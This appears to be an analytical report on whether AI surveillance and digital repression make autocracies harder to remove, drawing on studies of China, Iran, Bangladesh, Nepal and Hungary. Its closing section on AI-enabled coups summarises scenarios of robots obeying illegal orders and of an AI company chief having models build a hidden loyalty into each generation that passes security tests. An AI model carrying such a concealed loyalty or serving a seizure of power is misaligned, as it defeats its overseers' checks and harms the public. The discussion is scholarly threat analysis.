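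The effect also appears only when conditions favour protest. In quarters with average conditions, more police AI made almost no difference to unrest. Prefectures with more AI and cameras combined recorded somewhat more unrest, perhaps because police kept buying the technology where trouble persisted. A ruler would still value help when protest is more likely, but weather that favours protest is a much milder test than a failed economy or a disputed succession.

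Police contracts also helped the companies that won them. Beraja and colleagues studied companies whose first police contract came from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years, these companies had produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. Before the contracts, the winners' output had followed the same trend as other companies'. Product counts are a crude measure of innovation, though the result held when the researchers counted only new products and major upgrades.

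Together, the two findings suggest a loop in which unrest leads to police purchases, the purchases pay for better software, and the software makes the next unrest easier to contain. Beraja and colleagues argue that this loop could entrench an autocracy while keeping it innovative. But they say in a footnote that they do not think China's political stability comes mainly from AI, adding "(yet)".

### Linked records and political arrests

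Research on an older technology shows more clearly how police use the information they collect. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) studied the Golden Shield Project, through which China's police linked population databases, identity checks at hotels and stations, and internet monitoring, and later added street cameras.

Xu starts from the premise that an autocrat can discourage protest either by arresting committed opponents or by keeping everybody else content with welfare payments, hospitals and farm spending. Arrests are cheaper, but they work only if the police know whom to arrest. Otherwise, the ruler has to spend money on large groups of people, most of whom were never going to protest. Better surveillance should therefore bring more arrests and less public spending.

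The police ministry introduced the project in stages, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had a finished system with changes over the same years in counties that did not. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. After the first stage ended in 2005, counties with finished systems increased their spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 3.6% to 11.6% more than the others, depending on the statistical method.

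The second stage put cameras in 660 pilot counties, in systems that began operating in 2008, 2010 and 2012. On average, pilot counties detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than they would have otherwise. The average for all counties was 0.13, so political detention in the pilot counties nearly doubled. The result held when Xu left out Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where repression is heaviest.

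Welfare and farm spending still rose in counties with surveillance, but more slowly than elsewhere. The combined shortfall in welfare, education and farm spending was about 60% larger than the extra spending on security, so a shift of money to the police cannot explain all of it. If Xu is right, surveillance also reduces public spending on people who have never opposed the government, because officials have less need to win them over.

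Xu identified the 40 or so prefectures with finished systems from a list of police bureaus that the ministry had commended for excellent work, and those bureaus might have raised their spending anyway. The two groups' spending had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes this less likely. The prisoner numbers come from a database kept by a US congressional commission, which cannot know of every detention.

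By 2017 the pilot counties were detaining no more political prisoners than the others. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that dissidents may have learned to hide, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters for judging how entrenched a government is, because dissidents in hiding are still a source of opposition.

### Protest and collapse across countries

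The Chinese studies cannot measure effects on survival, because the Communist Party stayed in power throughout. Measuring those effects requires data from many countries, including some whose governments fell. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, extended the Geddes dataset of autocratic regimes to 2017 and added an index of digital repression. The index combines experts' ratings of how far each government monitors, censors and shuts down social media, filters and shuts down the internet, and replaces popular platforms with ones it controls.

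An increase of one unit on this index, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowered an autocracy's chance of facing any anti-government protest in the following year by 4 to 6 percentage points, from an average of 58%. The effect is modest, but protests have become a serious threat to dictatorships. According to the dataset, protests brought down 16% of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000 and 23% of those that fell between 2001 and 2017, while the share brought down by coups dropped from about a third to about 9%.

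The results for survival are weaker. Comparing different autocracies, Frantz and colleagues found that one more unit of digital repression was associated with a yearly chance of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, against an average of 3.7%. Two other standard statistical methods did not confirm this. When they followed the same government over time, increases in digital repression had close to zero effect on its chance of collapse. The comparison over time is better evidence about cause because it removes lasting differences between countries. In the comparison between autocracies, governments that were already secure may have had more time to build censorship systems.

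Finding no effect is weak evidence that none exists, though, because the sample contains only 41 collapses in roughly 1,100 years of rule. If those years were split equally between governments with high and low digital repression, the two groups' yearly collapse rates would have to differ by about 2.3 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual level. Even if digital repression halved the risk of collapse, a dataset of this size might well miss it.

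Even if the 1.3-point difference is real and entirely causal, it would lengthen a typical government's rule from about 18 years to about 28, which is far from permanent.

The index is also a poor measure of AI. Shutting down the internet takes little skill, and South Sudan's average score is higher than China's. The third-highest score, behind only North Korea and Turkmenistan, belongs to the Tunisian regime that fell to an uprising in 2011. Sudan and Bangladesh rank in the top fifth, and both governments fell after mass protests after the sample ended, Sudan's in 2019 and Bangladesh's in 2024. These few cases don't disprove an average effect, but they show that governments with high scores can still fall.

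### Protests that never start

Dictators and their opponents both anticipate what the other will do, which makes the effect of technology hard to read from protests alone. Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, built a mathematical model of this contest. The government chooses how much effort *r* to put into preventive repression, meaning surveillance, censorship and arrests that stop an opposition from organising. The opposition chooses how much effort *p* to put into mobilising people. Neither can see the other's choice beforehand. The government falls only if prevention fails and the mobilisation then succeeds:

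chance that the government falls = [1 − *S*(*r*)] × *G*(*p*)

*S*(*r*) is the chance that prevention works, and *G*(*p*) is the chance that an opposition, once organised, brings down the government. Both rise with effort, which takes resources. Dragu and Lupu assume that new technology reduces the resources both sides need, since phones help activists organise and help police track them.

In the model, better technology always leads to more preventive repression, because repression becomes easier and the government expects a more active opposition. The opposition's effort can rise or fall, because organising also becomes easier but the police are more likely to crush the attempt. Preventive repression always becomes more likely to succeed, but the government's overall chance of falling can increase or decrease.

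Suppose, for illustration, that a government prevents opposition from organising 60% of the time, and that opposition that does organise wins 20% of the time. The government's chance of falling is then 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%. If a new technology raises the two rates to 80% and 30%, the chance of falling drops to 6%. But someone who studied only the protests that got going would see their success rate rise by half and wrongly conclude that technology was weakening autocrats. If prevention had improved only to 70%, with organised opposition still winning 30% of the time, the chance of falling would have risen to 9%.

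In the model, even a technology that helps only the opposition increases preventive repression, because the government prepares for the extra opposition activity. The technology still leaves the government worse off, so the government would block it if it could.

Dragu and Lupu also suggest that some of the worldwide decline in torture and political killing may be due to better prevention, since governments commit most of this violence against people who have already mobilised. Frantz and colleagues, however, found that increases in digital repression went with increases in torture and political killings, which they explain by saying that better information helps security forces find the people they want to hurt. Both effects could be real, with prevention reducing massacres while surveillance makes violence against individuals easier, but the evidence so far does not separate them.

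In *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022), Dragu and Lupu apply their argument to Egypt. Hosni Mubarak's government was not very good at digital surveillance and fell in 2011. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi's government learned from this, and Egypt has not had a comparable protest movement since. Using surveillance to prevent opposition may be part of the reason, as they say, but Egyptian security forces also killed hundreds of protesters in August 2013, and fear of a repeat would also keep people from protesting.

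The model treats the government as a single actor, so it cannot represent coups. It also leaves out how surveillance changes what citizens know. Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* models a government that has to decide whether to repress people without knowing how they feel. Citizens expect a better-informed government to repress more, which can spread fear. But when citizens have access to public information, surveillance can also give them a chance to coordinate, and dissent can grow.

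### How people get used to being watched

Surveys and experiments on ordinary citizens suggest that the effect of surveillance changes over time. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) argues that surveillance in China makes people follow everyday rules because they police themselves and watch one another, but that this effect fades as people get used to the monitoring and revise their estimate of the consequences of not complying. A study done soon after the cameras go up could therefore overstate their long-run effect. A fading effect would also fit the closing of Xu's gap in political prisoners.

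A government can also benefit when people get used to surveillance and stop minding it. In *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, Xu (2023) gave college students in two regions of China different information about how surveillance operates. Digital surveillance damaged trust between people less than surveillance by human agents did, which Xu attributes to the absence of a person intruding into private life. Frantz and colleagues cite an estimate that East Germany's secret police needed about one spy for every 66 citizens. Many citizens knew that a neighbour might be informing on them. If cameras cause less resentment, a government can watch more people before it provokes a backlash.

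Somebody still has to act on the information that surveillance collects. The sociologist Han Zhang calls the monitoring of both the public and the local agents who police it a two-layer panopticon, after the prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) summarises his argument that information alone does not prevent protest, and that autocrats used to have very little ability to check whether local police and neighbourhood workers were really patrolling and reporting. The Xinjiang police app monitors both the public and these local agents. A test of surveillance that counts only cameras and software would miss its use in monitoring the agents.

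### From fewer protests to longer rule

Most protests in China are brief, involve a few dozen or a few hundred people, and target local officials, as Dragu and Lupu point out. Stopping them makes a city police chief's job easier but doesn't necessarily make the Communist Party safer. It could even hurt the party, because a protest over unpaid wages, for example, helps the leadership see which officials are failing. Researchers cited by Frantz and colleagues found that Chinese censors often leave up posts about local corruption for the same reason.

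The biggest gap in these studies is that none measures whether surveillance prevents coups or splits in a ruling party. Insiders overthrew more than two-thirds of the dictators who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008. Xu argues that surveillance should make military takeovers less likely, because a ruler who can stop protests early depends less on soldiers. The argument is reasonable but untested, and whoever runs the surveillance system also gains power.

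The protest data could make AI look more effective than it is if police with better technology are also better at keeping protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors generally allow reports of local unrest, that the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia recorded similar numbers, and that the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. This is a good defence of the Chinese data, but it doesn't apply to the cross-country results, where the index of digital repression includes internet shutdowns, which make protests harder to report as well as harder to organise.

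Governments also choose their own technology, which can bias estimates of its effect in either direction. Nervous governments buy more surveillance because they expect trouble, which makes the tools look ineffective. Rich and well-organised governments also buy more, but they would have lasted longer anyway, which makes the tools look more effective than they are. Within China, researchers can reduce this problem by using differences in weather and the staged introduction of the technology. Nobody has found an equivalent method for comparing countries.

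These results justify lowering the starting range of 2% to 5% a year by up to about a third for a government with strong digital repression, to roughly 1.3% to 3.3%, though they are also consistent with no reduction. The cross-country data and the prisoner records end in 2017, and the Chinese unrest data end in 2020, before ChatGPT and before Chinese police began adding DeepSeek to their systems in 2025. The estimates therefore cover linked databases, cameras, internet controls and face matching, but not software that can read a suspect's messages, summarise a case file or monitor conversations in Uyghur. Researchers could repeat the weather test on police purchases of language models if the finance ministry keeps publishing the contracts.

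## Where AI control fails

The best estimates suggest that digital repression makes autocratic governments slightly harder to remove, but they are also consistent with no effect. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) suggest why the effect might be small. They accept that AI can recognise people the police already know, filter predictable content and sort leads for human reviewers. But they doubt it can search a whole population for opponents nobody has yet identified, because rulers who try this run into weaknesses that autocracies had long before computers.

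### The calibration dilemma

A system that looks for unknown opponents estimates how likely each person is to be one and, like face-matching software, needs a threshold for action. A low threshold leads the police to punish many harmless people (false positives), whose anger can create new opponents, while a high one leaves more real opponents (false negatives) free to organise. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

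False positives accumulate because opponents are rare. The table uses invented numbers for a country with 10 million adults, of whom 1,000 are organising against the government.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of organisers flagged | 90% | 40% |
| Share of harmless people flagged | 1% | 0.01% |
| Organisers flagged | 900 | 400 |
| Organisers missed | 100 | 600 |
| Harmless people flagged | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |
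| Chance that a flagged person is an organiser | 0.9% | 29% |

A 1% error rate means the system wrongly flags nearly 100,000 of the almost 10 million harmless people it screens. At the lower threshold, more than 99% of the people on the police's list have done nothing. At the higher threshold, the list is short enough for the police to work through, but it leaves out most of the organisers.

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. Some trade-off does survive any improvement, but it can shrink. Suppose the police run a second check on everyone the looser system flagged, using different information, and that the second check is as accurate as the first. It would leave 810 organisers and about 1,000 harmless people, which is twice as many organisers as the stricter system catches, for the same number of false positives. The gain would be smaller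 in practice because real checks tend to make the same mistakes. Someone with suspicious friends, for example, will probably also have suspicious phone records. Still, investigators have long worked by narrowing down a long list, and software that can read messages and case files lets them do it with less work.

The political damage from a false positive also depends on what the police do with it. If software only prompts an extra check of people's records and they never learn of it, they won't be angry about it. Anger matters to a ruler only if the angry people can threaten him. In Xinjiang, the authorities used crude rules to select people for mass detention and still kept control of the region, probably because most of the people they harmed belonged to minorities with few allies elsewhere in China.

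Surveillance mistakes may provoke little or no anger, because people can get used to surveillance, as they seem to with censorship. Zirui Yang's research, summarised in PoliSciData's *Censoring the Small Stuff*, suggests that Chinese citizens show so little opposition to censorship because they come to see it as normal when it spreads beyond clearly political subjects.

### Citizens who hide their views

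People change their behaviour once they know what the police are looking for. They leave their phones at home, wear masks and move from public posts to private chats. The signals a model has learned then stop identifying opponents, and the police have to find new signals. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe this as a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

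Censorship has a related problem, because people who fear punishment don't write down what they think. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. The more a government represses, the less its AI can learn from what people post. According to Farrell (2023), *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, Yang tested this by running 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, through a Chinese social media company's political sensitivity model. Self-censorship made the model much worse at spotting sensitive posts. Training it on more Weibo posts barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where users could speak more freely, improved it significantly.

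Free speech on foreign platforms can therefore help China's censors. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, thinks the help is limited, because people inside China use puns, homophones and references that rarely appear on those platforms. Nathan Law, a former Hong Kong legislator, advises Chinese users of foreign platforms to write as plainly as they can, so that censors cannot collect new coded phrases from them.

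Yang's experiment is a poor guide to the newest systems. Ryan and colleagues found that Chinese companies and police were using large language models by 2025. These models learn from text written in many countries, so their training probably already includes much of the foreign material that Yang had to add. They should also be better at guessing what an unfamiliar joke means. Censors can already act quickly when they know what to look for. In September 2025, a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing whether people might live to 150. Law reports that discussion of the exchange surged on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed it, and that one user's private WeChat joke about immortality never reached his colleague.

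The data problem probably remains worst in a crisis, when many people suddenly say things they have never said in public and the government most needs the system to work.

### Officials who game the figures

Much of the information in a ruler's computers still comes from officials who have reasons to distort it. Anastasopoulos and Lian worry that software makes the results look more trustworthy than the reports they are based on.

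China's zero-covid policy, which tried to stamp out every outbreak through mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns, gave officials strong reasons to distort infection figures. By May 2022 the authorities had punished more than 4,000 local officials over outbreaks, according to a Bloomberg count cited by Thornton (2023) in *The A4 Movement*. Reported infections fell in the weeks around the Communist Party's congress in October, then rose sharply. Pei (2023), in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, sees two possible reasons: local governments tightened restrictions for the congress, or the health authorities under-reported cases. On 23 December the health authorities reported 4,128 infections in a country of 1.4 billion, though they later identified that day as the peak of the wave. Mass testing had mostly stopped by then, so the implausibly low figure could reflect missing data as much as dishonesty,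 but either way it would have been useless to a leader relying on it.

Officials can also use a system for their own purposes. During zero-covid, the Health Code phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red status that could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter a public place or leave home. In 2022, after a corruption scandal at rural banks in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. The system did what the officials wanted, but the public also saw that a health measure could be used against people with complaints about their savings.

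A ruler can try to solve this problem by using AI to watch his officials. China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Gunitsky reports in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026) that local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the people it was watching. But Nagawa argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026) that leaders can now merge records that were once kept in separate systems and punish disloyal civil servants in large numbers.

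The Zero Trust software found corrupt officials, but it failed because the leadership did not protect it from their resistance. Another leader, or the same one after a scare, could decide that such software was worth a quarrel with the bureaucracy. Gaming by officials is therefore a weakness that AI can reduce, if the ruler is secure enough to use it against the people who administer his government.

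### Police who choose whether to act

Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that the people who enforce a ruler's orders can still shirk, defect or disobey, no matter how much the ruler can see. Fully automated enforcement would remove this weakness, but no government has it.

Enforcement is also expensive. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan (about $199 billion) on keeping public order in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion yuan. He says it is unclear whether AI has reduced this spending much, since human reviewers and analysts still have to check what the software finds.

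A ruler who replaces police, censors and clerks with software also comes to depend on the engineers who run it. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who came to install and depose emperors. They decide which alerts reach the ruler, and in a crisis they could delay a warning or switch off a camera feed without anyone noticing. When IT workers began to leave Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the government tried to keep them by subsidising their mortgages and sparing them from conscription. Most autocracies cannot build advanced AI and would have to rent it, which would make them partly dependent on foreign companies and those companies' governments.

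A small group of engineers may still be easier to control than a large police force, because a ruler can pay a few hundred people very well and watch them closely. He then risks betrayal by a few engineers whose work he cannot check, rather than mass disobedience, such as soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd.

### The White Paper protests

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main test case is the end of China's zero-covid policy. On 24 November 2022, a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed at least ten people. The district had been under lockdown for more than a hundred days, and many people blamed the lockdown for trapping the residents. Officials made things worse by blaming the victims' poor "self-rescue skills". Crowds marched in Urumqi, and students elsewhere held vigils.

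A student at a college in Nanjing stood holding a blank sheet of paper after someone removed posters commemorating the dead. A video of her spread online, and protesters in Beijing, Shanghai and other cities copied her. The sheets had no words for a filter to match. Thornton counts protests in at least 39 cities that weekend, and some people in Shanghai called for Xi and the Communist Party to step down. On 7 December the government dropped most of its restrictions.

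The protests showed that surveillance on this scale could not stop people from gathering in dozens of cities at once, though it was much better at finding them afterwards. Deccan Herald's *How China’s police used phones and faces to track protesters* describes devices that imitate mobile phone masts and record every phone that passes. One protester, Zhang, knew about the facial recognition cameras but had underestimated the phone trackers. The police detained organisers and the most outspoken protesters, and often let followers and onlookers go with a stern warning.

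There were false positives too. Wang Shengsheng, a lawyer in Zhengzhou, received more than 20 calls in a few days from protesters or from friends and relatives of people in detention. She told the news agency AFP that many callers from Beijing could not understand why the police had contacted them when they had only walked past a protest (AFP, via Channels TV, 2022).

The police response shows how a government can ease the calibration dilemma. Police used a very low threshold to decide whom to contact and a much higher one to decide whom to detain, so most of their mistakes led to an alarming phone call instead of years in prison. The authorities also ordered more equipment. Shanghai's Xuhui district ordered a system of 620 cameras covering a street where people had protested the month before, according to procurement documents described in Biometric Update's *Surveillance states*. Documents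 for a Beijing protest site specify that cameras should recognise people in masks or sunglasses, but they don't show whether the cameras can do so.

The Health Code is a weak example of AI failing to predict dissent, because it was designed to find infection. Its colours depended mostly on where people had been and whether there were cases nearby. Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that rigid controls and unexplained errors made people angry. But their anger is better evidence of what happens when a government confines its whole population than of how well software can identify opponents.

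### Why zero-covid ended

Anastasopoulos and Lian use the term "threshold whiplash" for cycles in which a government tightens control, meets a backlash and then loosens abruptly. China's zero-covid policy is a good example if the protests forced the government to end it, but several people who have studied that decision give more weight to other causes.

Pei argues that the Omicron variant had made zero-covid ineffective and that the policy had become unbearably expensive. Manufacturing had contracted for four months in a row, and he estimates that zero-covid added 229 billion yuan ($33 billion) to health spending in 2022. Xi also had less political reason to continue once the party congress gave him a third term. On 10 November, two weeks before the fire, the leadership approved 20 measures that relaxed some rules. Pei concludes that the protests were a secondary cause that turned a gradual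 exit into a sudden one.

Zhuoran Li argued in The Diplomat (2023) that local governments went further than Beijing intended in lifting COVID controls. Li wrote that the central government's signals were vague, and that after Guangzhou ended its lockdown on 1 December, other cities followed for fear of being left behind. ChinaSource's *The Collapse of Zero-COVID* quotes Deborah Seligsohn, a political scientist who was in Beijing at the time, as saying that there were too many cases for the testing system to handle. Deng Yuwen, a former deputy editor of a Communist Party newspaper, told the South China Morning Post that the protests had been a major political factor in speeding up the change.

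These accounts agree more than they seem to. Omicron was going to end zero-covid sooner or later, and the protests probably brought the end forward. The timing fits, since the government's pandemic task force was still promising on 22 November that the policy would not change, and a vice-premier signalled a shift eight days later. But the case is weaker evidence for the calibration dilemma than Anastasopoulos and Lian suggest, because a faster-spreading virus would have defeated the controls even if nobody had protested. The Communist Party stayed in power after it dropped the policy.

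### Fear without accurate identification

People may obey because they believe the cameras see everything, whether or not this is true. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff". It gives rulers more obedience than their technology could enforce, but it also worsens the dictator's dilemma. Once people see the system fail, they may stop fearing it.

The evidence for a sudden loss of fear is thin. China's surveillance was not entirely a bluff, because the police did find many protesters afterwards. Mistakes can also spread fear as well as anger, since people who got a call after walking past a protest may well have concluded that the system could detect even more than they had thought. Global Voices makes a similar point about Russia, where the government has less need to display force if people know it can identify them later from recordings.

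Iran is the best evidence that AI control can fail. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the rules on covering their hair, but women kept breaking them. In January 2026, millions of people across all 31 provinces joined the largest protests since 1979. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that the government survived through extreme violence, including live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

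AI could identify most of the opponents in protests of that size, but no police force could arrest them all. If 500,000 of the 10 million adults in the earlier example took to the streets, the system with the lower threshold would flag 450,000 protesters and 95,000 other people. The government's survival would then depend on whether its forces were willing to shoot protesters.

### Bangladesh, Nepal and Hungary

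Since 2024, protesters in Bangladesh and Nepal and voters in Hungary have removed governments that had digital tools of their own. Feldstein and Joshi attribute part of the opposition's success in each country to technology. In Bangladesh and Nepal, young protesters used phones and social media to mobilise people against nepotism and corruption. In Hungary, the government's opponents exposed corruption and reached voters through channels outside the state-controlled media.

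Sheikh Hasina's government in Bangladesh, an electoral autocracy, shut down the internet in response to student protests in July 2024. Its security forces killed hundreds of people. The protests continued, the army would not keep using force to impose her curfew, and she fled the country in August. Her government could intercept phone calls, but an internet shutdown is a crude tool that also disrupts businesses and deprives the police of information.

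Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms in September 2025. Within days, young people already angry about corruption protested, the police shot 19 of them dead, and the prime minister resigned. The ban gave millions of ordinary users a grievance. A surveillance system with a low threshold for flagging people as threats creates the same problem on a smaller scale. But Nepal was a troubled democracy, and its police had nothing like China's linked records, so the government's fall is weak evidence about autocracies.

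Hungary had the most capable security services of the three. Viktor Orbán's government had bought Pegasus, an Israeli spyware program that can take over a phone, and in 2025 it passed a law that let police use facial recognition on people attending a banned Pride march. A huge crowd marched in Budapest anyway, and the police decided not to fine the marchers. Orbán lost the election in April 2026. He had weakened the media and the courts over 16 years, but he still held elections the opposition could win, and he left office when he lost. Spyware and cameras could have helped him more if he had been willing to jail his opponents.

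None of these governments had a system like Xinjiang's, so their failures don't show how a better-equipped government would fare. A list of failures is also weak evidence that surveillance tools don't work, because a few governments that have them would lose power every year even if the tools worked well. With 92 autocracies in the world, each with a 2% to 5% chance of ending in a given year, about two to five should fall annually. If digital repression cut that chance by a third everywhere, one to three would still fall. The tools are also spreading. Feldstein and Joshi report that the average country's score for digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025.

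## Judging whether control could become permanent

AI-enabled control still depends on police officers, officials and engineers, who can refuse an order, falsify a report or leave the country. People who think control could become permanent expect more advanced AI to take over these jobs and do none of these things. Their argument builds on an older one about why totalitarian governments fell.

### Caplan's estimate

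Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, made that argument in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He thinks totalitarian governments were very secure as long as their leaders stayed committed. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and might have ruled for life if he had been less aggressive abroad. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Economic failure did not threaten these governments either. They were safest while millions of their subjects starved, and reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good.

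Caplan thinks the weak point was succession. Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, released most of the slave labourers and told the party some of the truth about Stalin, which demoralised it. Three decades later, Mikhail Gorbachev lost control of his moderate reforms. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping freed much of the economy, and China stopped being totalitarian but remained an autocracy.

Caplan thinks the successors of totalitarian leaders softened their rule mainly because freer countries existed. Senior officials saw that people abroad were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A government can cut its elite off from the world, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it cannot borrow foreign ideas and falls behind until its neighbours can remove it at little risk. A totalitarian government would escape this dilemma only if no free countries were left. Caplan's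 worst case is therefore a world government that turns totalitarian.

He did not expect surveillance to do much to make a regime permanent. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and better cameras would not have exposed a sceptic rising quietly through the party. He worried more about brain scans that reveal private doubts, genetic screening of party members, and medicine that stops rulers ageing.

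Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last a thousand years or more. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25% if the number falls to one.

He admits that these are guesses, and they don't fit together well. He also writes that a world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than even odds, a 25% chance of lasting tyranny under such a government gives a total above 12%. A total of 5% is possible only if the chance of a single world state is 20% or less. The 250-fold gap between 0.1% and 25% is the more useful part of the estimate, because it implies that nearly all of the danger comes from the loss of independent countries.

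### What advanced AI could add

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could provide the stability that Caplan's dictators lacked. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They claim that AGI could store a ruler's goals without loss and staff institutions that pursue those goals faithfully. They also claim that such an institution could defend itself for millions of years if it already dominated the world.

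A constitution or a will preserves only what its writer thought to put down. An AI system that had learned a ruler's views in detail could answer questions about cases he never considered, and copies would protect it from damage. If a computer keeps three copies of every digit, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and uses the value that most copies agree on, it makes a mistake about once in 3,400 digits. With five copies, it makes one about once in 100,000. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them far enough apart that one earthquake could not destroy them all. Finnveden and colleagues are confident about storage, and there seems little reason to disagree, but someone would still have to carry out the preserved instructions.

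Faithful AI staff are harder to guarantee, because systems that learn on the job might change their goals, as people do. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could often reset its systems to a tested state, use fresh copies to supervise experienced ones, and put hard decisions to many copies that had each been given the evidence in a different order. If some idea kept corrupting the systems, the institution could ban it, or even stop research. They think it more likely than not that an institution could remove nearly all internal drift if it wanted to, though they can't rule out every source.

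To defend itself, a dominant institution could build loyal AI systems that outnumber people and assign one to watch each person. In 2022, computing power roughly comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching China's 1.4 billion people around the clock would cost about $120 trillion a year, roughly the output of the whole world economy. But Finnveden and colleagues cite estimates that the price of computation has fallen 6-fold to 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the yearly cost per person would drop from about $88,000 to $100 in 12 to 38 years. They also think much less surveillance would be enough if it stopped rivals from building up military power or leaving for space.

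They claim only that all this is feasible, and say little about how likely it is. Their argument depends mostly on two assumptions. One is that somebody learns to make AI reliably loyal, which nobody yet knows how to do. The other is that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance.

Dominance also makes it easier to keep AI loyal. An institution without rivals could make do with AI of roughly human ability, check it by slow and expensive methods, and forbid anyone from building anything better. A government with rivals can do none of this safely, because it has to keep up with their AI. The argument for millions of years of stability is therefore much weaker for one autocracy among many, which is the case a foreign ministry faces.

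### What AI would have to do to close each exit

To remove the threat from insiders, AI would have to replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs, or at least make their refusal harmless. In one scenario from *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a country buys robot soldiers in a hurry during a military crisis. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so in some situations the robots follow illegal orders. In another, a popular president replaces civil servants with AI systems that put his directives first. A ruler who got this far could then replace his closest allies.

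Such a ruler would need robots as well as software. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But robots are still far from matching people at every physical task.

The same technology gives insiders a new way to take over. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way, and somebody who controlled part of an automated army would not have to persuade any soldiers. Davidson and colleagues also warn that the head of an AI company could have its systems build a secret loyalty to him into each new generation, until military robots that had passed every security test obeyed him instead of the government. The threat would then come from the few people with access to the AI, whom Gunitsky and Schneier call "digital praetorians", rather than from generals.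 A coup by one of them would replace the regime but leave the country under authoritarian rule.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, listed four tools whose main use is to prevent uprisings. Swarms of armed drones could follow every citizen. AI surveillance could read all electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. Propaganda could come from a personal AI agent that gets to know someone over years and gradually shapes their opinions. A "virtual Bismarck", named after the nineteenth-century German chancellor, could advise the ruler on strategy.

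Drones would do the most to close off this way of ending a regime, because crowds have usually won when soldiers would not keep shooting. They would also make surveillance errors less dangerous for the ruler, because the anger of wrongly flagged people could not spread to the forces protecting him. Amodei's evidence is weakest on propaganda. He cites people who have become deluded or romantically attached through talking to chatbots, but these cases fall far short of showing that AI could change a population's mind about its government.

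A population can also put pressure on a ruler by refusing to work. Davidson and colleagues argue that strikes would lose their power once AI could do the strikers' jobs. This would require an economy that runs with very few people, which is much further off than a police force that runs with very few people.

Exit through succession depends on the ruler dying and on his heirs being free to do things differently. Medicine might delay the death. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer if nobody aged. The gain is small because most dictators lose power before they grow old. If AI closed the other exits, far more of them would stay in power long enough for ageing to matter, so the estimate is a weak reply to Caplan.

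A ruler who wanted to bind his successors would have to give control of the army and police to an AI system that none of them could alter. 80,000 Hours describes an AI that keeps enforcing a dead dictator's goals in this way. But if the ruler can change the system's orders while he is alive, whoever takes over his position can probably change them too. If he locks the orders to prevent this, he can't change them himself, even if he changes his mind or finds a mistake.

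Nuclear weapons already largely protect the governments that own them from being overthrown in a war, since no foreign army has ever overthrown the government of a nuclear-armed state. A smaller autocracy without nuclear weapons would need AI weapons good enough to deter an invader, or a protector that had them. But AI could also weaken the protection that nuclear weapons provide. Amodei suspects that very capable AI might locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches, though he is not sure that any of this is possible.

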